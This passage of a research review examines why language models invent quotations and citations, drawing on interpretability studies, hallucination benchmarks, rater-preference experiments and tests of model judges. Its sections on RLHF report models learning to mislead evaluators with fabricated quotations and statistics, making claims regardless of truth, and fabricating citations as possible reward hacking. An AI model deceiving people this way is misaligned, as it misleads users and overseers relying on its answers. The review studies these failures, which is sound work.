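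The argument is also weaker for exact quotations than for dates or names. A model that can't recall the wording of a remark has almost no chance of guessing it, so a strict marker would almost never give it credit for trying. But markers are not always strict. Kalai and colleagues warn that the language models used to mark several of the benchmarks they examined may sometimes accept a bluff. A marker that checked only the gist would accept an invented quotation that fits the speaker much more often than a random one. Human raters may also encourage invention if they prefer a confident quotation to an admission of ignorance.

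### How a familiar name can prevent an "I don't know"

Incentives can explain why a model guesses in general, but not why it declines to answer about one person and invents something about another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. They used the copy to trace which features led to an answer, then changed those features' activity in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

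Researchers tested a model with a made-up name, Michael Batkin. When the model was simply continuing text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked it which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The researchers traced this apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. An unfamiliar name makes them more active.

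A well-known name has the opposite effect. When the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When they switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies, such as "Hypothetical".

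A model can recognise a person's name without having the answer to a question about them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less widely known member of their own team, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

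Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently his name was familiar enough to keep the model from saying "I don't know", even though it could not name one of his papers. Once it started to answer, it used its information about him to name a plausible paper.

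An invented quotation could arise in the same way. When a user asks for a politician's comment on a strike, recognising the politician's name may stop the model from abstaining, even if it has no record of the comment. The risk would then be greatest for moderately famous people, because a model would tend to decline questions about unknown people, and its training data would include the best-known remarks of very famous people many times. Researchers could test this by asking for quotations from people at different levels of fame and counting how often the model abstains.

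The evidence for this mechanism comes from a few examples in one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. Some results did not fit the mechanism. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They also had to change the features' activity a great deal to get interesting effects, which suggests to them that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their account agrees with earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used a different method and found features for known and unknown people and things that affect whether a model answers.

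### Likeness or caricature?

A model that works from a general impression of a person might exaggerate that impression. Its invented quotations would then misrepresent the speaker's views as well as their words, for example by making a mild critic of a policy sound like a fierce one.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, studied this problem in simulations of social groups, which some researchers use in place of survey participants. They defined an answer as a caricature only if it meets two criteria, individuation and exaggeration. *Shachi* (2025), which describes a system for simulating groups of people, repeats the CoMPosT experiment with an older model and explains both scores. The individuation score tests whether answers written for a persona, such as a member of a political party, can be told apart from the model's answers for a default persona. The exaggeration score measures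 how far the answers amplify the features associated with that persona and topic.

Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were highly susceptible to caricature, as were its simulations on general, uncontroversial topics. One possible reason is that most groups have no distinctive view on such topics, so the model has only the group's label to work with. For example, a simulated environmentalist asked about a favourite meal may talk about carbon emissions.

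These results may not apply to named individuals. A model has usually been trained on much more specific material about a cabinet minister than the word "conservative" provides. But news reports tend to quote a politician's most striking lines, and opponents repeat the ones that sound worst. A model trained on this material could portray a usually moderate politician as more extreme.

The imitations in the Question Time experiment did not sound much like speech. Their style probably drifted towards the model's usual prose rather than exaggerating how each panellist talks. Some imitations also changed a panellist's position, but Herbold and colleagues did not report whether the new position was more extreme.

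The news audit's published examples are not caricatures either. Perplexity made Graham sound milder, and it invented a council spokesperson who could have been speaking for almost any council. These examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an invented quotation may be convincing because it is bland and gives readers little to object to.

A caricature could also convince people if it matches what they already think of the speaker. Readers who know a politician mainly from hostile headlines might find an exaggerated quotation more believable than a real one. Researchers could test this by scoring real and imitated answers for exaggeration in the same way, then asking people with different opinions of the speaker which answers are real.

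### How often leading models guess

If guessing depends on training as well as on missing knowledge, models that know similar amounts should differ in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about named people and things, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave descriptions that matched the subject for 38.8 per cent of the questions. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0 per cent and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained on most of the rest and Gemma almost never abstained.

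*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports results for newer models on a test of factual knowledge. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models cannot search the web and are told that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. The main score adds one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a 50 per cent threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

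The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Those are the questions it answered wrongly, answered only partly correctly or declined to answer. A rate of 60 per cent therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to 60 per cent of those questions, not 60 per cent of all questions.

In autumn 2026, leading models ranged from 4 to 59 per cent on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current set of questions, gives the lowest figure for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The firm reported the highest figure in November, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

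A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B has one of the three lowest, at 8 per cent, and the "1.7B" in its name indicates that it is tiny by current standards. A model can also be right most of the time and still have a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best main score, 67, and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. The difference between these figures implies that it gives wrong answers to about 12 per cent of the questions. Since it fails on only 21 per cent, its hallucination rate must be around 57 per cent. It gives few wrong answers because it has a lot of knowledge, but when it lacks an answer, it guesses more often than not.

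The rate of guessing can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the earlier set of questions, it fell from 92 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. A model can therefore guess much less without answering fewer questions correctly. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that models guess because of training and incentives as well as missing knowledge, although the results do not show what OpenAI changed.

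The incentives have begun to change too. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15 per cent, with 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for avoiding hallucination. With these weights, a model that answers half the questions correctly and has never guessed gains from a guess only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Even before this version of the index, the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's high ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues had called for such penalties in the rankings that developers already care about.

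Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2 to 2 per cent on the day the company announced the model, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model is much higher, at 51 per cent, partly because it leaves out every question the model answered correctly and because the firm chose questions that are difficult for leading models.

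None of these figures measures how often models invent quotations. The questions in AA-Omniscience have short, exact answers such as names, dates and numbers, and the instructions encourage the model to abstain. People who ask for a news summary or a biography rarely add such an instruction, and they don't ask for a single fact that the model could decline to give. gpt-oss-20b invented a timeline of Monperrus's life, though it abstained on 56 per cent of the questions in *KGHaluBench*.

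## Do human raters prefer answers with invented quotations?

A direct test would show raters two answers identical except for one quotation, which is real in one answer and invented to fit the speaker in the other. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers have instead varied the number of citations, the tone of an answer, or whether the whole answer is false, so the evidence on quotations is indirect.

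*What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) suggests that a direct test would be practical. Its 100 judges, who ranged from literature specialists to school pupils, read short passages and chose between two quotations that suited each passage about equally well. They tended to choose the less clichéd one. Researchers could use the same design to pair a genuine quotation with an invented one. If raters like to be surprised, a bland invention like the Birmingham council spokesperson's sentence might lose to a livelier genuine quotation.

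The nearest existing experiment offered people a choice between a falsehood and an admission of ignorance. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, recruited 71 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant compared five pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know. The instructions explained that ChatGPT admitted in one answer that it might not know, and gave false information in the other. Participants chose the false answer in 247 of 355 comparisons, or about 70 per cent. (One of the paper's tables reverses the labels, but the text and abstract agree on this result.)

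In another version, 80 participants made the same kind of choice and then had to say whether a sentence from the answer they had chosen was true. If they got this wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. They still chose the false answer 68 per cent of the time.

If these participants read the instructions, they preferred a false answer without believing it. Yet when the researchers asked what mattered to them, they rated accuracy above confidence, and some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something. The participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and did not need the information for anything. They might also have rejected the false answer if the alternative had been an honest paraphrase instead of an abstention.

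### How a vote becomes a reward

Developers usually convert preference ratings into rewards with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives answer A the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The predicted chance that raters prefer answer A is the logistic function of A's score minus the other answer's score. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance, and a larger lead brings A's chance closer to 100 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that the predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If A wins a share *p* of the votes, the score difference that predicts this share is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

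Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that many raters compare an answer containing a made-up quotation with an otherwise identical answer containing an honest paraphrase. Twenty per cent of them check the quotation, find that it is fake and choose the paraphrase. Of the other 80 per cent, seven in ten prefer the answer with the quotation because it is livelier. That answer therefore gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the votes, and its reward is ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 higher than that of the answer with the paraphrase.

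| Raters who check | Votes for the fake | Reward of the fake minus reward of the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 29% | 50% | about 0 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 |

If seven in ten of the raters who don't check prefer the fake, it stops winning once about 29 per cent of all raters check (1 − 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.29). If nine in ten of them preferred it, 44 per cent of raters would have to check. If they had no preference and voted at random, even a few raters who check would make the fake lose. The fake therefore wins only if the raters who don't check also like something about the invented quotation.

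A small advantage in reward can have a large effect on the model. The size of the effect depends on *β*, the weight developers give to the penalty for departing from the model's earlier version. If training balanced reward and penalty perfectly, which real training only approximates, it would multiply the odds of the fake over the paraphrase by e^(0.24/*β*). With a weight of 0.1, the odds would rise about elevenfold, so a model that had written the paraphrase eleven times as often as the fake would now write each about equally often.

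The example also assumes that the reward model can tell the fake quotation from a real one. If it cannot, raters who caught most fakes could still train it to favour quotations, as long as most of the quotations they saw were real.

### Votes for answers with more citations

Search Arena, a public website, provides the largest body of evidence on how people respond to signs of support in an answer. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and vote for the answer they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 of these votes, collected over seven weeks in spring 2025. The site had users in 136 countries, and only about a fifth of their questions were simple requests for a fact.

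The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which ones were associated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209). By the formula, an answer with a one-unit lead in citations on the study's normalised scale, and otherwise evenly matched, would win about 55 per cent of the time. Longer answers had a larger advantage (coefficient 0.334).

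Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the claims attached to them. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into separate claims and compared each claim with the web page it cited. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, so an answer gained almost as much from an irrelevant citation as from a supporting one. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

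Some of the irrelevant citations accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source. An altered quotation with a link to the real article is a similar error. Voters who do not open the link see a claim with a source, and apparently rate the answer more favourably for it.

But the analysis is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. A model that cites many pages may also give fuller or more current answers, and voters may have liked those qualities instead. Links also differ from quotations because readers have to open a link to check a claim, while a quotation puts the supposed evidence in the answer itself. This could make an invented quotation more persuasive than an irrelevant link, or it could make suspicious readers more likely to search for the words.

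### Mistakes on a public leaderboard

Search Arena began as a section of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which ranks models by visitors' votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal explain in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that Chatbot Arena also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but scores each model rather than each answer. Researchers have also used its votes to train reward models.

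Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. It argues that voters skim for a couple of seconds, then reward length, bold headings and confidence. Surge sells human rating services to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to criticise a site where volunteers do similar work for free.

In one of its examples, a visitor compared two answers about a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer said that she speaks it when she first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly said that she speaks it on arriving in Oz. The voter may have accepted the wrong occasion for this real line because Dorothy could plausibly have said it at either moment. In another of Surge's examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

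These examples show that a false answer can win a vote, but not how often this happens. The 52 per cent measures disagreement, which includes differences of taste as well as errors of fact. If every vote were a choice between two answers, random votes would disagree with Surge about half the time, so the voters would have done no better than chance by Surge's standards. Miroyan and colleagues found higher agreement on Search Arena, where three experts reviewed 100 comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time.

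Miroyan and colleagues, who include creators of the leaderboard, also defend such votes in general, arguing that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from the answer, so a vote records a personal preference and not a verdict on correctness. This argument is reasonable for a request for a poem or travel advice, but less helpful for a line from a film, because whether somebody speaks it at a certain moment is a matter of fact. Surge acknowledges that the leaderboard's operators correct for voters' liking for emojis and length, but argues that such corrections cannot make up for poor votes.

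Arena has commercial interests of its own. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service has reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest funding, describes a new Arena ranking that considers, among other things, whether models credit statements or facts to the wrong source.

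Zhao and colleagues simulated apathetic visitors by replacing 10 per cent of the votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places in the ranking. Random votes add noise but do not favour invented statements. A shared preference for confident or well-documented answers is more worrying, because collecting more votes only measures that preference more precisely.

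Careless ratings may also lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data about harmful content, and the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They found that the inconsistency was systematically biased. This may not apply to invented quotations, because the wording of a quotation, unlike harm, is a matter of fact.

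### Confidence and the errors raters miss

Controlled experiments can show more clearly what raters overlook. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of paid crowdworkers to mark specific errors in models' answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The tasks included summarising news articles. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

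Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, and so did inconsistency, which meant misrepresenting information in the request. A summary that changed a quotation from the article would contain an inconsistency. These ratings suggest that a model would often be rated lower for declining to answer than for getting a detail wrong, as in the choices that Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues studied.

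Hosking and colleagues also gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, then compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful checks of a smaller sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

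Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This could be because raters liked confidence or because they thought good answers sounded confident. A direct quotation probably makes an answer sound more assertive than "She seems to have objected to the cuts", but the researchers did not study quotations separately. Fluency may also help inventions, as it probably helped the imitated answers in the Question Time experiment.

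### Training a model on human approval

If raters miss certain errors, training may teach a model to make those errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reading-comprehension questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A small Llama 2 model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model that was itself trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage and were paid more if they chose correctly.

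The evaluators approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, an increase of 9.4 percentage points, but its accuracy barely improved. They accepted 70.2 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent before training. They used the full three minutes in both cases, so they had not become lazier.

Fabricated evidence was one reason. The model already invented support for its wrong answers before training, but that support was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence supported the argument. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model included passages marked as quotations, with economic figures credited to named researchers. Wen and colleagues classify this statistical evidence as fabricated, but an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct.

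This is the closest evidence that training on human preferences can improve an invented quotation. However, the examples were selected, and Wen and colleagues did not count how many of the accepted errors depended on fabricated passages. Their evaluators also judged whether an answer was correct rather than choosing the better of two answers.

The researchers also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only for correct answers. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This version was not rewarded for persuasive explanations, and its arguments often left evaluators unsure. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding human approval rather than from reinforcement training itself.

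#### When the model does not know

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case more like a missing quotation, where the model lacks the fact that a user wants. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they define bullshit as speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant had private information that the cheapest product had the feature, private information that it did not, or no information either way.

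When the information was missing, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 per cent of cases before training for immediate user satisfaction and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was absent, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had not become much more confused about the truth, but that its statements depended less on those beliefs.

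A model with no record of a politician's comment is in much the same position as the shop assistant with no record of a product feature, and both could still give a satisfying answer. But the shop is an extreme case, because the customer wants one particular answer and cannot check it before buying. Someone who asks what a minister said may have no preference about the reply. The models were also small, and developers have long since replaced them.

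People may not be good at recognising this kind of language either. Liang and colleagues asked participants to identify empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, misleading half-truths and unverified claims in models' answers. Agreement between participants was very low, at 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who cannot agree on whether a claim is unverified are unlikely to penalise it consistently.

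#### Do preferences cause the fabrication?

More recent work suggests preference ratings are only part of the cause. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared twelve versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and Naboulsi used databases and a model judge to check whether the cited works existed.

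The odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after training on example answers as in the base model. After training on preferences, they were about 17 times as high as in the base model, and a final stage made no further difference. Most of the increase came before the models learned from any preferences. The example answers may have taught them to cite without giving them the knowledge to cite correctly. Base models also cited very little, so few of their answers could contain a fabricated citation.

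Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, and not whether the works existed. It scored the fully trained model's answer above the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs, and in 79 per cent when Naboulsi included only pairs whose citation counts differed by no more than one. So a rater who judged by appearances would reward the models that fabricate more, but no human rater took part. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may be causing the fabrication, but that this is unproven because the study did not change the reward during training.

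### Would expert raters choose better?

Most of these raters were volunteers or crowdworkers in a hurry. Developers can also pay specialists and give them the sources and more time, and there is some evidence that such raters respond differently to citations.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The raters were 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, and 1.8 points more likely to win if it drew on a more varied set of sources. Both effects had the same direction but were larger in a set of 169 comparisons by raters who had doctorates or were studying for them.

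This appears to contradict Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to get more votes. The analysis may explain part of the difference. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety, so their result means that researchers disliked answers that added citations without drawing on a wider range of sources. The researchers also compared answers that drew on the same retrieved documents, so an extra citation was less likely to mean that a model had found something new.

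In the smaller set, the raters also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. An answer with one standard deviation more mismatches was about 10 percentage points less likely to win. Penalising a possible fabrication is sensible, but a rater can see a mismatch without opening a source. The result therefore does not show that the raters compared claims with the cited papers, and an invention whose citations matched the reference list would avoid this penalty. Hou and colleagues warn that "even experts are not immune" to lazy judgments about citations.

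Giving raters more time may not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues trained another version of their reading-comprehension model with a reward model that had learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit. The share of the model's wrong answers that evaluators accepted within three minutes still rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Untimed ratings in training therefore did not prevent the model from becoming more misleading, though the result does not show that evaluators with more time would have been fooled.

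Careful raters disagree on some questions even with unlimited time. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to assess answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement was low on every aspect, including reasoning and writing style. It is much easier to settle whether a minister said a particular sentence, but a rater who gives one overall preference has to weigh that against these matters of taste.

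Expert ratings seem to produce steadier rankings. MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about work by Tamara Broderick and her colleagues, reports that removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed the top model on one public platform. On a platform with expert raters and better questions, the researchers had to remove 83 of 2,575 votes to change it. Many of the most influential votes on the platforms they examined looked like mistakes, perhaps misclicks. But a steady ranking may still favor invented quotations, since experts who all liked the same plausible invention would also produce stable results.

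Experts help most if they check quotations. In the worked example, the fake loses once about 29 per cent of raters look it up, and a team of paid specialists with the source open could probably exceed that. Checking is easy when an answer links to the article it quotes, because a rater can search the page for the words. It is much harder without a link, or when the speaker might have said the words somewhere else, as with the Birmingham council spokesperson's sentence. A rater who doubts such a quotation but likes the rest of the answer might still vote for it.

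## Do models acting as judges reward or excuse invented quotations?

Specialist raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge instead. Its verdicts may be used to rank models on a benchmark or as rewards in training. In most studies the judge cannot look anything up, and it has learned from text in which a source usually makes a claim more credible. Researchers have tested several times whether such a judge rates an answer higher when it cites a fake source. They have done far less work on whether a model would excuse an invented quotation when asked how wrong it was.

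### Adding a fake source to one answer

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built CALM, a system that makes a small change to an answer and checks whether a judge's verdict changes. To test for authority bias, they took 150 pairs of answers from public preference data and had GPT-4-Turbo invent a source (a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person) for one answer in each pair. Six models then chose the better answer, with and without the fake source. Because a judge's verdict can vary even when the answers are unaltered, the researchers also measured how often each model repeated its verdict on the original pairs.

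| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Fake quotation | Fake book | Fake web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 75.8% | 76.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 74.5% | 78.5% | 80.5% |

Averaged over the three kinds of fake source, GPT-4o kept its verdict 79 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when the test was repeated unchanged. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 87 and 92 per cent, a gap that could be partly chance with so few pairs. GPT-4-Turbo was hardly affected.

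Fake web addresses affected all six judges less than fake quotations and books did. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be because web addresses are short and very common in the text models process. The differences are small in absolute terms, however. GPT-4o's figures for quotations and web addresses differ by about ten pairs out of 150.

The fake quotations were close to in-character fabrications. GPT-4-Turbo had to choose a very famous politician or scientist "who might plausibly have commented" on the topic. Because every quotation had to be plausible, the results cannot show whether a plausible speaker sways a judge more than an implausible one. The template had places for a name, a year and the topic of an interview, but none for the quoted words, so the judges may have seen only an attribution in brackets at the end of the answer, as if the famous person had said the same thing.

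CALM also counts changed verdicts without recording their direction, so a judge that switched to the answer with the fake source would get the same score as one that switched away from it. In an example from Ye and colleagues, GPT-3.5 compared two answers to a question about whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen. It first preferred the answer that explained why people misjudge the trend. When the researchers added a fake web address to the other answer, GPT-3.5 chose that one and praised its World Bank statistics.

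Ye and colleagues write that the judge cited the fake reference as its justification. But the explanation they quote does not mention the fake link, and the World Bank statistics were already in the original answer. The link may have made the statistics seem more credible. GPT-3.5 may also have changed its verdict at random, as it did for about 9 per cent of unaltered pairs.

Earlier researchers describe authority bias as an explicit bias, meaning that judges openly state a preference for answers with citations. Later work suggests that developers should not rely on judges to disclose such preferences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers labelled answers by their supposed source. Judges favoured experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources, but their written explanations often did not mention the labels. If fake quotations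 influence judges in the same way, developers may find no sign of it in the judges' explanations.

### When references lower the score

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that seems to contradict CALM. The researchers tried to raise a small Llama 3 model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a model judge, here GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model. In one version, they added a list of references on the general subject to the end of every answer. In the other, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to the question and spread them through the Llama model's answer in a formal academic style.

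Both tricks lowered the model's score, by 49 per cent with the list and by 48 per cent with the scattered references. GPT-4o-mini often called the citations "unnecessary".

Several differences in design could explain this. The references in the first version were real but often had little to do with the answer, while CALM's were invented to match the topic. Feuer and colleagues added several references to each answer, while CALM added only one. CALM's judges also had to consider depth and level of detail, whereas Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions call for concise answers, which could have led its judge to penalise padding.

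The results are also easier to reconcile than they look, because a judge that penalises superfluous references would change some of its verdicts in CALM too. A news answer with one quotation on the right subject is more like CALM's altered answers than like an answer stuffed with references, so a judge that penalises the stuffing might not penalise the quotation.

A judge could also let an invented quotation pass because it gives little weight to small errors. Feuer and colleagues altered another model's answers in various ways and again used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13 per cent. Making the answers as concise as possible lowered it by 63 per cent, and making them sarcastic by 96 per cent. In a separate test with four judges, the marks for style had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall marks. An altered quotation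 is usually a smaller error than a reversed fact, and it may improve the style.

### Wrong answers with invented citations

The direction of the effect is clearer when one answer is known to be wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A Llama model added fabricated citations to the wrong answers. One question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100 per cent. The right answer was that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong answer cited a made-up 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as documenting that phones die.

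Three judges chose between the answers under ordinary instructions, then after a warning about authority bias, then after criticising their own first verdict. The table shows how often they chose the right answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | With a warning | After self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
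| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Without a warning, Gemma did no better than chance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on verdicts like these would score the right answers about 1.3 higher than the wrong ones with Claude as judge (ln(0.788/0.212) ≈ 1.31), but only 0.04 higher with Gemma. A model trained on Claude's verdicts would therefore still learn to prefer the truth on average, while one trained on Gemma's would learn almost no such preference.

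The experiment added citations, but the Llama model also rewrote the right answers to sound casual or unsure, so a judge might have rejected them for their tone. In a companion test without citations, the right answers sounded hesitant and the wrong ones certain, yet Claude chose correctly 99 per cent of the time and Gemma 93 per cent. This suggests that the invented sources caused most of the errors.

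The warning's success may not carry over to ordinary use, because it addressed the exact changes the researchers had made. It told judges to ignore citations and not to penalise an answer for sounding unsure. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier studies in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the instructions were meant to counteract them.

Letting a judge check the evidence does not fully solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* describes two judges that assessed the transfer of 200 rows of data to a new database. Both inspected the database and confirmed that every row had arrived. One had also read a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work beforehand, and it failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is a single illustrative case, and the note made the judge too harsh rather than too generous. But it suggests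 that a judge could find the original of an altered quotation and still defer to a source that vouches for the altered version.

### Citations that make true claims look doubtful

Fake sources may also affect a model when it is answering, not judging. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested this with AuthorityBench, a collection of 220,564 prompts built from claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half the claims are true and half false. Each appears with a real or a fabricated citation, and also without one for comparison. Seven models responded to the prompts, four of them to a sample of 15,000.

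AuthorityBench counts a response as a hallucination if a small model, Qwen3-8B, labelled it as one after reading it alongside the correct answer. The label would typically mean that the response endorsed a false claim, but when the claim was true, Khurana and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the response denied a correct fact. The hallucination rate is the share of responses with this label, excluding the few refusals.

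Adding a citation of either kind raised the rate in all seven models, averaged over true and false claims. Fabricated citations on true claims had the largest effect. They raised the rate from about 18 to 37 per cent in GPT-5.4 mini, from 32 to 47 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 22 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 3 points in DeepSeek V3.2. On true claims about general knowledge, the rate reached 78 per cent for Llama.

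Khurana and colleagues' figures contradict their statement that true claims with fabricated citations were the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24 per cent of these claims and on 42 per cent of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek, the figures were 16 and 19 per cent respectively.

Khurana and colleagues leave to future work the question of why fake citations do the most harm to true claims, but their results on false claims suggest a possible explanation. In Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations reduced hallucination on false claims by between 7 and 14 points. A citation that looks odd may make these models less likely to accept the claim it accompanies, which helps only when the claim is false. Citations from the wrong field, such as a medical journal cited for a point of law, tended to cause more errors than citations from the right one.

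This explanation does not fit every result. Fabricated citations made the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini slightly worse on false claims, as if those models took the citation as support. Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models, so suspicion of fakes cannot be the only cause. A yes-or-no label also doesn't show what went wrong, because a response that accepted the fact but vouched for the invented source might have received the same label as one that denied the fact.

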